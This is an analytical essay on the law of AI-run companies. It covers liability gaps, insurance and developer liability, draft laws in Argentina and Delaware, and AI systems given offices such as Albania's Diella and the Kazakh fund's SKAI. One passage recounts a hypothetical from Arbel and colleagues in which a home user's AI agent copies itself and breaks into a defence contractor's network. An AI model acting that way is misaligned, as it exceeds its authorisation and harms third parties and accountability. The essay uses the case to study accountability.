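Work on the bill stalled for a while. Ybarra (2026), in *Senado*, reports that the governing party revived it in committee on 11 August. Specialists who spoke to the senators disagreed about the bill, according to La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026). El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that, after weeks of objections, the government decided later that month to change the bill, and that the main change would concern automated companies. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party in the Senate, said that each such company would need identifiable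 humans who answer for it.

Lawyers had pressed for something like this. *¿Puede una empresa dejar sus decisiones en manos de la inteligencia artificial?*, an article in the same business newspaper, iProfesional, argues that the law accepts companies with limited liability but has never accepted one with nobody responsible behind it. Its argument concerns directors, who owe duties of care and loyalty and whom a court can hold to account when the company's money runs out.

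The effect of Bullrich's change depends on what "answer for" means. If the responsible human must pay for harm that he could have prevented, he has a reason to check what the AI agents are doing, but if he only receives letters and attends hearings, he is just a contact person. A separate bill in the Cámara de Diputados, the lower house, also covers automated companies and DAOs, and includes "human responsibility" in its title, *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana*.

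Nobody can register an automated company in Argentina yet. The government's bill was still before the Senate in October. Even if it passes, little would change in 2026, because under the preliminary draft the new law would take effect 180 days after publication.

### Delaware's plan reaches Congress

Delaware's officials argue that AI agents are already doing business and that the state should learn how to regulate them. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee behind the draft, told a June meeting that the bank Morgan Stanley already lets AI agents use stock trading platforms, and that nobody is clearly accountable when such agents go wrong. The agents' current use is a fair reason to run a trial, but Callahan overstates the gap in accountability, since courts would normally treat a trade by the bank's software as the bank's own.

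Money is another motive. Company taxes and fees bring in more than $2 billion a year, about a third of the state's revenue, and Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez told the AI Commission that a new type of company would be "a huge benefit" to it. Spotlight Delaware also reports that in April the investor Mark Cuban urged some state to let people form companies with AI agents, and Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" The draft sets the annual tax at $1,000 for each AIC. At that rate, it would take 20,000 of them to raise company revenue by one percent, so the trial itself would earn almost nothing. Delaware would earn more later if it became the usual home for AI-run companies. LoPucki predicted that governments would compete in this way.

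Several law professors doubt the plan serves anyone but owners. Christopher Bruner of the University of Georgia told WHYY that it lacks an overall approach to the harm AI-run companies might do. David Hoffman of the University of Pennsylvania called it "a solution in search of a problem". Andrew Baker of the University of California expects "an overly generous liability shield", according to TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*.

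Hoffman's strongest criticism is that a business that wants only a liability shield has little reason to apply. An ordinary LLC already limits its owners' liability and can let an AI system make its decisions, without a committee's approval or proof that it has enough capital. The AIC would offer some extra protection, because a member of a well-funded AIC could not be held liable merely because the AIC was its instrument. It would also settle whether an AI system can formally be a manager, and it might free the business from a licensing rule. A few companies may find these advantages worth the trouble.

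Baker's fear is harder to judge because the minimum capital hasn't been set and the duty to add money can be read in two ways. If the Secretary of State sets the minimum at $10,000 and the courts reject the literal reading, Baker will probably be right.

Frank Burns, a Democratic state representative, also thinks the protection would encourage businesses to use riskier AI models. He told Delaware Public Media that much of the drafting happened before recent security breaches by AI agents became public. Griffith replied that the subcommittee had worked hard to keep Delawareans safe and that the law would be a controlled trial.

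In July, Patibanda-Sanchez and John Nay announced in *Fortune* a public-private partnership to develop rules for these companies. Nay runs Norm AI, a legal technology firm, and wrote the *Science* article with Gervais. The state paid his firm $10,000 for consulting in September. Griffith said her subcommittee's work was separate from this. Even so, a firm that sells AI legal services has an interest in how the state regulates AI-run companies.

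The partnership attracted the attention of James Comer, a Kentucky Republican who chairs the main investigative committee of the US House of Representatives. According to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026), he wrote to Meyer on 26 October. He was concerned that the proposal could protect powerful AI companies and their investors from "responsibility for reckless harmful actions". He asked for all the administration's documents on the policy, including its discussions of AI and liability, by 9 November. TechRadar reports that he also demanded safety assessments and raised the possibility of federal legislation.

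Meyer dismissed the timing, five days before an election, and said that the state would wait for "the political winds" to die down. But a federal law would threaten Delaware more than a letter. Burns, who shares some of Comer's doubts, warned that Delaware could lose its company business if Congress took over company law. The trial would earn almost nothing in its first three years, which makes it a poor reason to take that risk.

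At the end of October the draft had not gone to the governor or the legislature, because the wider AI Commission still had questions about it. Legislators expect to take it up in 2027. It will need the votes of three-fifths of the members of each house because it imposes a new tax. Nobody can form an AIC until it passes.

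## Who pays when an AI-run company causes harm?

An AI-run company pays for the harm it causes until its money runs out, and limited liability normally leaves the injured person with the rest of the loss. A company is judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could award, so it has less reason to prevent accidents.

*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) notes that start-ups already selling AI legal services can face potential liability far greater than their assets. These start-ups are short of money because they are new. The greater worry is that owners of AI-run companies will deliberately keep them underfunded.

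### When is a precaution worth buying?

The economist Steven Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how a shortage of assets changes behaviour. An owner who cares only about money chooses the amount of care that minimises

*c* + *p*(*c*) × min(*H*, *K*)

Here *c* is the cost of care, *p*(*c*) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, *H* is the harm an accident would do, and *K* is the company's assets. The formula uses min(*H*, *K*), the smaller of *H* and *K*, because a company can't pay more than it has.

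Say an AI-run company delivers parcels with 50 self-driving vans and has $5 million in assets. Each year there is a 5 percent chance that one of its vans causes a crash that does $10 million of harm. Better testing would cost $100,000 a year and cut the chance to 1 percent.

The company can lose only $5 million, so testing, which costs $100,000 a year, saves it 4 percent of that $5 million, or $200,000 a year in expected damages. Suppose the owner then splits the business into 25 companies, each with two vans and $200,000. Only the company whose van crashes has to pay, so testing the whole fleet now saves only $8,000 a year, and the owner doesn't pay for it.

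| | If the owner had to pay for all the harm | One company | 25 companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most that victims can collect | $10 million | $5 million | $200,000 |
| Expected damages without testing | $500,000 | $250,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected damages with testing | $100,000 | $50,000 | $2,000 |
| What testing saves | $400,000 | $200,000 | $8,000 |
| Worth $100,000? | Yes | Yes | No |

The owner would need to split the business into only three companies, because testing costs more than it saves when less than $2.5 million is at stake.

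Shavell also looked at whether people go into a dangerous business at all. Without testing, the vans do $500,000 of harm in an average year, but the owner of the 25 companies expects to pay only $10,000 of it. She would run the business for a profit of $50,000 a year, even though other people lose far more than that.

These figures assume strict liability, under which a company pays however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a company that did the testing would pay nothing, so testing becomes worthwhile with $2 million at stake instead of $2.5 million. Shavell shows that negligence rules generally give poorer defendants more reason to be careful than strict liability does. But a company with only $200,000 would still have too little at stake to make testing worthwhile.

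The model leaves out reputation, conscience and criminal law. It also fits bystanders better than customers, because a pedestrian can't influence a van company through the price paid for its service. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, notes that customers who know about a risk will pay less for a dangerous service, which gives the firm a reason to make it safer.

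### Many companies, one model

Owners were splitting businesses into separate companies long before AI. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian was hit by a New York taxi whose owner, a company with two cabs, carried the minimum insurance of $10,000. He alleged that Carlton, a shareholder, had ten such companies. New York's highest court refused to hold Carlton personally liable on the facts alleged. It said the legislature should raise the minimum insurance if it was too low.

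Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that AI makes this much easier. His November 2026 paper, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), treats legal personhood for AI as a separate pool of assets with limited liability. He assumes that owners can create such entities at almost no cost, that many run on the same AI model, and that the model's developer currently bears only a small fraction of the harm its defects cause.

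The first assumption doesn't have to be exactly true. In the van example, the single company spends $150,000 a year on testing and expected damages, and the 25 companies spend $10,000 in total. At the $1,000 annual tax in Delaware's draft bill, 25 companies would cost $25,000 a year, so splitting would still save money. Human managers would add to that cost, but an AI system can run 25 sets of accounts about as easily as one.

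The second assumption matters most to insurers and anyone else who pools risks. A thousand AI-run companies might each have a 1 percent chance per year of causing $10 million of harm. If their accidents are unrelated, about ten happen in a typical year, and an insurer can plan for a bill of around $100 million. If the accidents all come from one defect in a shared model, most years have none, but about once a century all thousand companies cause harm together and the bill is $10 billion. The average annual cost is the same in both cases, but an insurer that had planned for unrelated accidents would go bankrupt when the shared defect caused them all at once.

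Zucca compares the arrangement to securitisation, in which a lender sells its loans to investors and then has less reason to check whether borrowers can repay. The developer is like the lender. The injured people are like investors who lose money only after someone else's stake has run out, except that they never agreed to the risk and could not price it.

Zucca finds that a developer would take the right amount of care only if it had to bear nearly all of the loss that the companies using its model can't pay. By comparison, securitisation rules make the lender keep at least 5 percent of the risk. If a two-van company caused a $10 million crash and left $9.8 million unpaid, a 5 percent share would make the developer liable for only $490,000. Zucca concludes that if nobody can observe the developer's safety work, the developer should bear the full harm its defects cause.

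### Minimum capital

A legislature could require every AI-run company to hold a minimum amount of money. A minimum of $3 million would stop the owner of the vans from splitting her business into several companies, because she could afford only one. It would also shut out a careful rival with four vans and $400,000.

Shavell illustrates this objection with a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars in losses, but the chance is so small that the expected loss is about $100,000. A rule that requires firms to hold $2 million excludes some firms that would willingly pay for the harm they cause on average. In his later model, the best minimum requirement is always lower than the harm a firm could cause.

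A flat capital minimum is hard on small firms, but one scaled to the size of the business, say $100,000 for each van, doesn't stop an owner from splitting the business into many companies unless officials count them all together. Twenty-five companies with two vans each meet the scaled rule just as well as one company with fifty. This is why Zucca thinks capital requirements for individual entities lose their force.

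Owners can also take capital out of a company before a victim gets to court. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI agents that do business on a blockchain, suggests having the agents post cryptocurrency as collateral. An owner can't quietly withdraw collateral that somebody else holds, but a legislature would still have to decide how much collateral is enough.

### Compulsory insurance

Insurance is less affected when an owner splits a business into small companies. If each two-van company must carry $10 million of insurance, each pays for its own small share of the risk. Ignoring the insurer's costs, each company's annual premium is $20,000 without testing and $4,000 with it. Across 25 companies, testing saves $400,000 a year, the same amount it would save an owner who had to pay for all the harm.

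The law has to make such insurance compulsory. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who might owe $100,000 would spend 70 percent of the premium on cover for damages he could never have paid himself. For a two-van company, that share is 98 percent. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports strong evidence from environmental law that firms with too few assets do behave this way, and that compulsory insurance can help.

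But insurance encourages care only if careful companies pay lower premiums. If the insurer can't tell whether the company did the testing, it charges the same price either way, and testing saves a fully insured company nothing. Insurance could then make things worse, because the original $5 million company would have paid for testing to protect its own money, and full cover removes that reason. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently for fear that insured people would be less careful. Shavell's 2005 paper finds that a minimum capital rule may work better where insurers can't observe care.

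AI-run companies are easier to insure in some ways and harder in others. An insurer could read an AI agent's logs, which record far more than most human managers write down. But the insurer would find it much harder to judge how a model will behave in an unfamiliar situation, and the developer may replace the model during the policy. *Acting with AI* (2026) notes that insurers, including Munich Re's subsidiary HSB, have begun to offer liability cover for AI. It also warns that insurance may make people careless unless liability depends on checks of how the system is constrained.

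Insurance is also difficult when many companies use the same model. If an insurer covers a thousand of them, one defect in the model could lead to claims against them all at once. The insurer might cap its cover or exclude shared defects, which would leave victims without compensation in the worst accidents.

A legislature could also order companies to do the testing instead of relying on premiums. Safety rules work even on a company with no money, as long as the regulator knows which precautions are worthwhile and can shut down companies that ignore them. Shavell objects that a company that follows the rules still doesn't pay for the harm it causes, so too many people will go into the business.

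### Making the developer pay

If one defect can cause crashes at a thousand companies, the developer is best placed to fix it. Ordinary product liability law already applies to some developers, and the new EU directive should make them pay for a larger share of the harm in Europe. Developers often limit their liability by contract, but those limits don't bind a pedestrian who never signed the contract.

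Zucca's remedy sensibly covers only harm from defects in the model, because a developer can't see whether a van company has ignored a warning or sent its vans out on icy roads. Courts would have to decide whether a defect or misuse caused the harm, and the developer and the company would each have good reason to blame the other. Compulsory insurance avoids some of that argument, because the insurer pays the victim first and can pursue the developer afterwards.

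Developers can be judgment-proof too. Few could pay $10 billion, so Zucca would require them to hold capital against the harm their defects might cause. He warns against copying insurance regulation, which requires enough capital to survive 99.5 percent of years. A shared defect with a 1 in 250 chance of causing disaster in a given year falls within the 0.5 percent that the rule leaves out, so a developer that cut the chance to 1 in 1,000 would have to hold just as much capital. The rule would give developers almost no reward for preventing the kind of accident that worries Zucca most.

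Freely downloadable models are a harder case because their developers earn nothing from the van company and may be abroad or have few assets. Full liability might stop some developers from releasing models this way. Whether that would be a loss depends on how dangerous the models are.

### Reaching the owner

Courts sometimes make a company's owners pay its debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. This is rare, and the law professors Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel compared it to lightning.

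Zucca proposes a narrower rule that would add up liability across all entities under common control. The 25 van companies would then be liable together, with $5 million at stake, and it would again be worth paying for testing. The court in the taxi case had already distinguished making Carlton pay from treating his companies as a single business. Zucca's rule would require reliable information about who controls each company, which the United States no longer collects from domestic companies.

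Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that people would use legal personhood for robots to protect themselves from liability. Their main example is the International Tin Council, through which a group of states tried to control the price of tin. When the price collapsed, the council could not pay its debts. Its creditors tried to sue the member states, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, found no rule that made the states liable. Bryson, Diamantis and Grant expected the same problem with any new kind of legal person, because judges have no precedents for holding those behind it liable, and they added that a robot might have nobody behind it at all.

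The Tin Council's creditors were mostly banks and metal traders, who had chosen to deal with it. A pedestrian hurt by an AI-run company is in a worse position, having made no such choice. The warning applies more to a robot that is its own legal person than to a new type of company, because company law already has rules on veil piercing, such as those in the Delaware and Argentine drafts. It applies fully to a company without owners. President Milei's announcement, according to Mint, left room for such a company, but his government's May draft does not.

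Some proposals would grant more personhood to more capable AI systems. *Examining Batenka’s Legal Personhood Framework for Models* points out that this would give developers the most protection from liability for their most capable systems.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) think in *How to Count AIs* that the right kind of registered company would make AI systems easier to hold to account. They imagine a home user who lets an AI agent speed up her internet connection. The agent copies itself, consults other companies' agents and eventually breaks into a defence contractor's network. By the time the FBI arrives, some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody admits to running the one that approved the plan.

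Their remedy is the "A-corp", a company run by AI systems and owned by humans whose names are on a public register. Each of its acts would carry a digital certificate, so a victim could trace the act to the company and then to its owners. The A-corp could not argue that one of its AI agents had exceeded its authority, because the law would not treat the agent as separate from the company. A victim would at least know whom to sue, which is an improvement on the FBI's position in the story.

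Even when victims know whom to sue, the company may not have enough money to pay them, and Arbel and colleagues would give A-corp owners limited liability by default. They argue that existing law can already reach many owners who could have prevented the harm, and that making an owner pay for harm she could not practicably have prevented would deter nothing. This overlooks Shavell's point that liability also affects whether people go into a business at all. An owner who can't control an AI agent can still decide whether to run it, how many vans to give it and how much insurance to buy.

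Their other reason is that limited liability would encourage people to register. But they also think voluntary registration won't be enough and that the law may eventually have to require it, which would make the encouragement unnecessary. They would accept more veil piercing, or even unlimited liability, if experience showed a need for it.

LoPucki, in *Against Limited Liability*, would not wait for that experience. He thinks limited liability for wrongs is an economic mistake in any company, partly because it puts firms that hold enough capital and insurance at a disadvantage. The van example supports this, since a company that keeps its $5 million together has to compete with one that has cut its yearly costs by $140,000 by splitting up. He also cites an estimate that limited liability costs the economy 20 percent of GDP, but a figure that large would need very strong evidence.

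Unlimited liability would discourage the owners of dangerous companies, but it would also discourage people from investing small sums in safe ones. Treating an owner's companies as one and requiring insurance would solve most of the van problem with fewer drawbacks. *The Agent Economy* objects to making the people behind AI agents fully liable because those people would then keep tight control of the agents, but tight control is an advantage when an agent drives vans.

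### Arresting the software

If a court can't find an owner, it might seize the AI system itself, as courts arrest ships. Leibo and colleagues suggest this for an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. A court could take its operating money or order the "arrest" of its core software.

Seizing software is less useful than seizing a ship, which is valuable, sits in one harbour and can't be copied. If the system runs on a model that anyone can rent or download, a seized copy is worth almost nothing at auction, and another copy can carry on the business elsewhere. The system's money is a better target, but a court can take cryptocurrency only if it can get the password or an exchange holds the coins.

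Even so, an arrest could stop a harmful system while a court works out who is behind it, if the company renting out the servers obeys the order. It might also prompt an owner to come forward, as it does at sea, where shipowners usually post security to get a vessel released. But an arrest does little to help when a company has few assets. If one of the two-van companies caused a $10 million crash, the vans would probably be the most valuable things a court could seize.

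## Can an AI system hold an office, or only act through the human who holds it?

No AI system is known to hold a public office with legal force. Election candidates have promised to let one decide for them, Albania's government gave one the title of minister, and two large investment companies brought one into the boardroom. A human kept the legal power in all of these cases, except possibly for a board seat in Kazakhstan.

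### Three election candidates

| Election | Legal candidate | What the AI system was meant to do | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor of Tama, Japan, April 2018 | Michihito Matsuda | Analyse the city's data and weigh up residents' petitions | 4,013 (about 9%) |
| MP for Brighton Pavilion, UK, July 2024 | Steve Endacott | Talk to residents and turn their views into policies | 179 (0.3%) |
| Mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, August 2024 | Victor Miller | Make all of the mayor's decisions | 327 (about 3%) |

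Matsuda put a robot on his posters and said that software would treat everyone fairly. Endacott, a businessman, offered voters "AI Steve", a talking version of himself that could hold thousands of conversations at once. A panel of local people would score the policies that came out of those conversations, and Endacott said he would vote in Parliament as the panel wanted. So the panel would have made the decisions, and the software would have served as a kind of opinion poll.

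Miller went furthest, planning to attend the meetings and sign the papers if he won but leave the decisions to a chatbot. He built it on an OpenAI model after the city refused him some public records, and called it VIC, short for Virtual Integrated Citizen. He thought it was more accurate about the records law than the officials were. Wyoming's secretary of state, Chuck Gray, objected that only a qualified voter can run for office, which rules out software. Miller stayed on the ballot because he was a qualified voter himself.

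During the campaign, OpenAI cut off Miller's access because it did not let customers use its models for campaigning. If it had done so after he won, a private company would have removed Cheyenne's real decision-maker by closing an account, a problem that no eligibility rule addresses.

A court would almost certainly not have forced any of the three to keep his promise. Germany's constitution expressly provides that members of its parliament are not bound by orders or instructions, and France's expressly makes binding mandates void. A mayor who has promised to follow a chatbot can change his mind as soon as he takes office, and the voters' remedy is to vote him out. All three candidates lost, so nobody knows how long any of them would have followed the software.

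### Albania's virtual minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped Albanians use the government's online services. That September, AP (2025) reported that Prime Minister Edi Rama had picked it as a "minister" in his new cabinet to tackle corruption. It was to handle public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services.

The presidential decrees that appointed the government did less than the announcement suggested. They made Rama, as prime minister, also responsible for setting up and running a virtual minister called Diella, but they did not appoint Diella to any office. The avatar addressed parliament during Rama's speaking time, and he explained that the decree had put Diella among his responsibilities, according to Koha's *"Diella" speaks in the Assembly*.

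Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike out these parts of the decrees. They argued that the president had invented a new kind of ministry and had given the prime minister duties found in neither the constitution nor any statute. The court rejected their request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

Most of the court's reasons are procedural. 24 Orë's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports that the judges saw the decrees as addressed to one person, Rama, and not as general rules that the court can review in the abstract. The members of parliament also lacked standing to sue over a dispute between state bodies, because they had not shown that anyone had taken one of their powers.

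The court answered the complaint that Diella did not meet the conditions for being a minister by saying that Diella was not a minister. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reproduces a passage in which the court describes Diella as a program with no legal capacity or rights of its own, to which the rules on eligibility and conflicting posts do not apply. Diella is also not a ministry, since it has no staff structure, assets or liability of its own.

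According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the judges then added some general principles. Using an AI system cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. The body or official to whom the law gave the power always remains responsible and cannot use the technology as an excuse. Public bodies need a clear legal basis for using AI, human oversight, and a way to suspend the system if someone may have tampered with its data. One judge agreed with the result but thought the court should have stopped after finding that the decrees were not general rules.

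Judges Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi dissented. They would have decided the case on its merits because, in their view, a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. They considered presenting software as a minister to be in conflict with the law on how the government is organised, and not just a matter of image.

Under the majority's reasoning, the government can keep the title because it has no legal content. That is a sound reading of the decrees, but the dissenters have a point about the public, who were told that they had an AI minister. The general principles may matter more than the result. A company that loses a tender on Diella's assessment could argue that the official with the power to decide never made the decision. But the court did not examine any actual use of Diella, so a later case would have to establish how much an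 official must do.

Diella may have had little use so far. The Balkan Investigative Reporting Network, a group of journalists, found in September 2026 that its role in tenders was still unclear. The head of the procurement agency told them that the project was still in development and that its technical specifications had only just been written, according to a news agency report in El País, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026). The same report says that nobody was ever named as legally responsible for Diella's decisions. The decrees do name Rama as responsible for running the system, but under the court's principles, responsibility for awarding a particular contract would lie with whichever official has the power to award it.

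Prosecutors have accused senior officials at AKSHI, the state agency that built and runs Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, and El País reports no sign that anyone misused the platform. But the case weakens the argument that software is harder to corrupt than a minister, because the people who configure the software may have relatives to favour.

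A narrower dispute concerns the use of the actor Anila Bisha's image and voice for Diella's avatar. Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) reports that Bisha has asked an administrative court to block Diella as a minister. She says she agreed to the use of her image and voice only for the online assistant. The government calls the claim meaningless.

24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* (2026) reports that Diella presented a new system of centralised procurement in a video message in November 2026. At the presentation, Rama announced a second AI system, Gjoni, which will handle a range of procurement procedures. *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* quotes him as promising that losing bidders will be able to check every page by hand, "contrary to what was said at the beginning". This is a sensible retreat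 from the original idea of taking human discretion out of tenders.

### Aiden Insight and SKAI

International Holding Company, a large Abu Dhabi investment group, announced in February 2024 that an AI system called Aiden Insight would attend its board meetings as an observer without a vote. A board may generally invite anyone to listen and advise, and it may also consult software, so the human directors still hold the office. Outsiders cannot easily judge whether the system's advice has changed any of the directors' decisions, because board meetings are private.

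Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, claimed much more in October 2025, when it presented SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) as an independent member of its board "with voting rights" (Samruk-Kazyna, *First in the Region*, 2025). The system analyses the fund's rules, the board's decisions since 2008 and other internal documents. It then took part in a meeting, chaired by the prime minister, on the fund's results for the first nine months of the year, according to *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (Prime Minister of Kazakhstan, 2025).

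The lawyer Yersain Ospanov notes that the Kazakh government, the fund's sole shareholder, elected SKAI as an independent director, and that the fund formally notified the Kazakhstan Stock Exchange of the election.

Even so, SKAI's vote probably does not count in law. Kazakhstan's statute on joint-stock companies allows only natural persons to be directors. Samruk-Kazyna also has its own statute, and SKAI's seat would be valid only if that statute or another made an exception. A national law on AI came into force in January 2026, but PwC's *The President signed the Law "On Artificial Intelligence"* (2025) lists its subjects as matters such as safety, transparency and accountability. A legislature that wanted to allow software on company boards would probably say so in company law.

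In most meetings an invalid vote would change nothing. If seven human directors approve a loan and one opposes it, the loan goes through whatever SKAI does. An invalid vote would matter if the human directors split four to four and SKAI cast the fifth vote for approval. The government is unlikely to challenge a director it elected, but a company that wanted to escape a contract with the fund could argue that the board never approved the contract.

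SKAI's independence is doubtful for a different reason. An independent director is supposed to have no ties that would make him reluctant to criticise management, but whoever maintains SKAI can change its instructions. Fergana News, which covers Central Asia, asked at the time whether the seat was just a publicity stunt. If SKAI's analysis is good, the fund could have had the same benefit by making SKAI an observer, as the Abu Dhabi group did with Aiden Insight.

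### Why the law requires a human being

Eligibility rules are the simplest obstacle to an AI system holding office. A candidate for the British Parliament must be at least 18 and a citizen of the UK, Ireland or certain Commonwealth countries. Albania's constitution lets anyone eligible for election to parliament become a minister, which excludes anything ineligible. These rules exclude software, although most of them were written long before anyone thought of it as a candidate.

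Public law also limits how far a human officeholder can delegate decisions. When a statute gives a power to a particular official, that official generally has to exercise it personally or through someone the law permits. British ministers cannot personally take every decision made in their names. In *Carltona v. Commissioners of Works* (1943), the English Court of Appeal held that civil servants may take decisions for their minister, because the minister answers to Parliament for what they do. It is uncertain how far this reasoning covers a computer, which is not a civil servant.

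In the Australian case *Pintarich v. Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a man who owed tax received a letter, produced with a computer template, that appeared to let him settle his debt, including interest, for a lump sum of more than A$800,000. He paid it, but the tax office later demanded more interest. Two of the three judges held that the tax office had never decided to waive the interest, because a decision requires someone to reach a conclusion in their mind and the responsible official had not done so. The third judge thought this view did not reflect how governments now work. On the majority's view, an official who forwards an AI system's output without thinking about it may not have made a decision, and a citizen who relied on that output can bear the loss.

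Legislatures can let a computer make official decisions without giving it an office. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 allows a benefits decision to come from "a computer for whose operation [an] officer is responsible", but the power to decide still belongs to the minister.

Most company laws also require directors, including nominee directors, to use their own judgment, but allow them to take advice. Delaware's corporation statute protects a director who relies in good faith on a report from an officer, an employee or a carefully chosen expert. Because the statute describes the expert as a "person", a director who consults a chatbot directly may not be protected, but one who relies on an analysis the finance director prepared with the same chatbot probably is.

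Relying on advice also has limits. The directors of Centro, an Australian property group, approved accounts that listed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Their staff and auditors had missed the error. In 2011 a federal judge held that the directors had still breached their duties, because they knew of the debts and would have noticed the error if they had read the accounts carefully.

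Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

An organisation may not avoid article 22 of the GDPR just by having an employee give final approval. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her credit score from SCHUFA, which argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Courts therefore have to ask how much the human contributed, even when a human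 signed the decision.

### How often do people overrule the machine?

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson, Mattea Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between job applicants for 16 occupations, some with recommendations from a simulated AI system. People who worked alone or with an unbiased system picked applicants of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one race, participants did too, in up to 90 percent of cases where the bias was severe, although they had the information they needed to disagree, including the applicants' CVs. Real hiring managers might be more careful because, unlike the participants, they have professional reputations to lose.

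Professional training helps only partly. In a trial in Pakistan by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues (2025), *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. All had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included checking its output. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73 percent on average, against 85 percent for those who got sound advice. The trial was small, and the doctors' scores would have been far lower if they had copied every error. But they missed some errors even though they knew that such systems make mistakes.

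A trial in a real court found much less deference. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers decided at random whether a judge saw an algorithm's recommendation before setting bail. An early analysis by Kosuke Imai, Zhichao Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that seeing it had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Eli Ben-Michael, James Greiner and colleagues (2025) analyzed 1,891 cases from the trial and found that the recommendations did not make the judge's decisions significantly more accurate. They also found that the algorithm alone would generally have done worse than the judge, largely because it was too harsh.

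These results are less contradictory than they look. The Wisconsin judge had long experience, heard from both sides and had information that the algorithm lacked. The algorithm was a simple scoring tool that gave recommendations without reasons. A modern AI system writes fluent reasons, which an official who knows little about the subject may find hard to resist. A newly elected mayor reading a chatbot's advice on drainage contracts is probably more like the people choosing between CVs than the judge.

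### The moral crumple zone

If the human adds little, it seems unfair to blame them when something goes wrong. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company that made it.

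One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots responded wrongly. Many accounts of the crash focused on their mistakes. Elish points out that automation had left pilots with little practice at flying by hand, then suddenly returned control to them in an emergency, with confusing information.

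A later accident fits her idea less well. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona while its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had a brake pedal and a duty to watch the road, so she bore some of the blame. But federal investigators criticised Uber too, because it had not supervised its drivers properly and had left one person to stay alert for hours in a car that nearly always drove itself.

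A retired bus driver who signs whatever lease an AI system drafts could, as landlord, put his savings at risk over a repair he never knew the software had put off. An official who approves an AI system's decisions could be exposed in the same way. The Albanian court's rule that responsibility always stays with the competent official prevents a minister from blaming Diella, an AI system. But applied to a junior clerk with 400 assessments to approve by Friday, the same rule would make the clerk a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they barely control.

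Human proxies should still bear responsibility, because liability gives anyone who can refuse to sign a reason to read the document first. But blaming them is unfair when they could not have done better with the time and information they had. In the clerk's case, responsibility should move up to whoever set the workload and chose the software.

### Should officials take AI advice openly?

Officials already consult AI systems. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he quite often asked chatbots for a second opinion. Critics replied that nobody had voted for ChatGPT. A few months earlier, *New Scientist* had used Britain's freedom of information law to obtain the ChatGPT records of the technology secretary, Peter Kyle. Kyle had asked the chatbot why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on.

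The criticism of Kristersson would also apply to officials who take advice from unelected speechwriters, economists or party donors. The mayor of a small town may have no lawyer on staff, and a chatbot that explains the records law would help both her and residents who want the records. AI advice also leaves a written trail, unlike a conversation in a corridor. If an official publishes the question and answer along with her decision, opponents can look for errors in the answer or put the same question to a different model.

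In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc report three experiments in the Netherlands, one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. Banning AI advice would not make officials think for themselves if they deferred to consultants instead.

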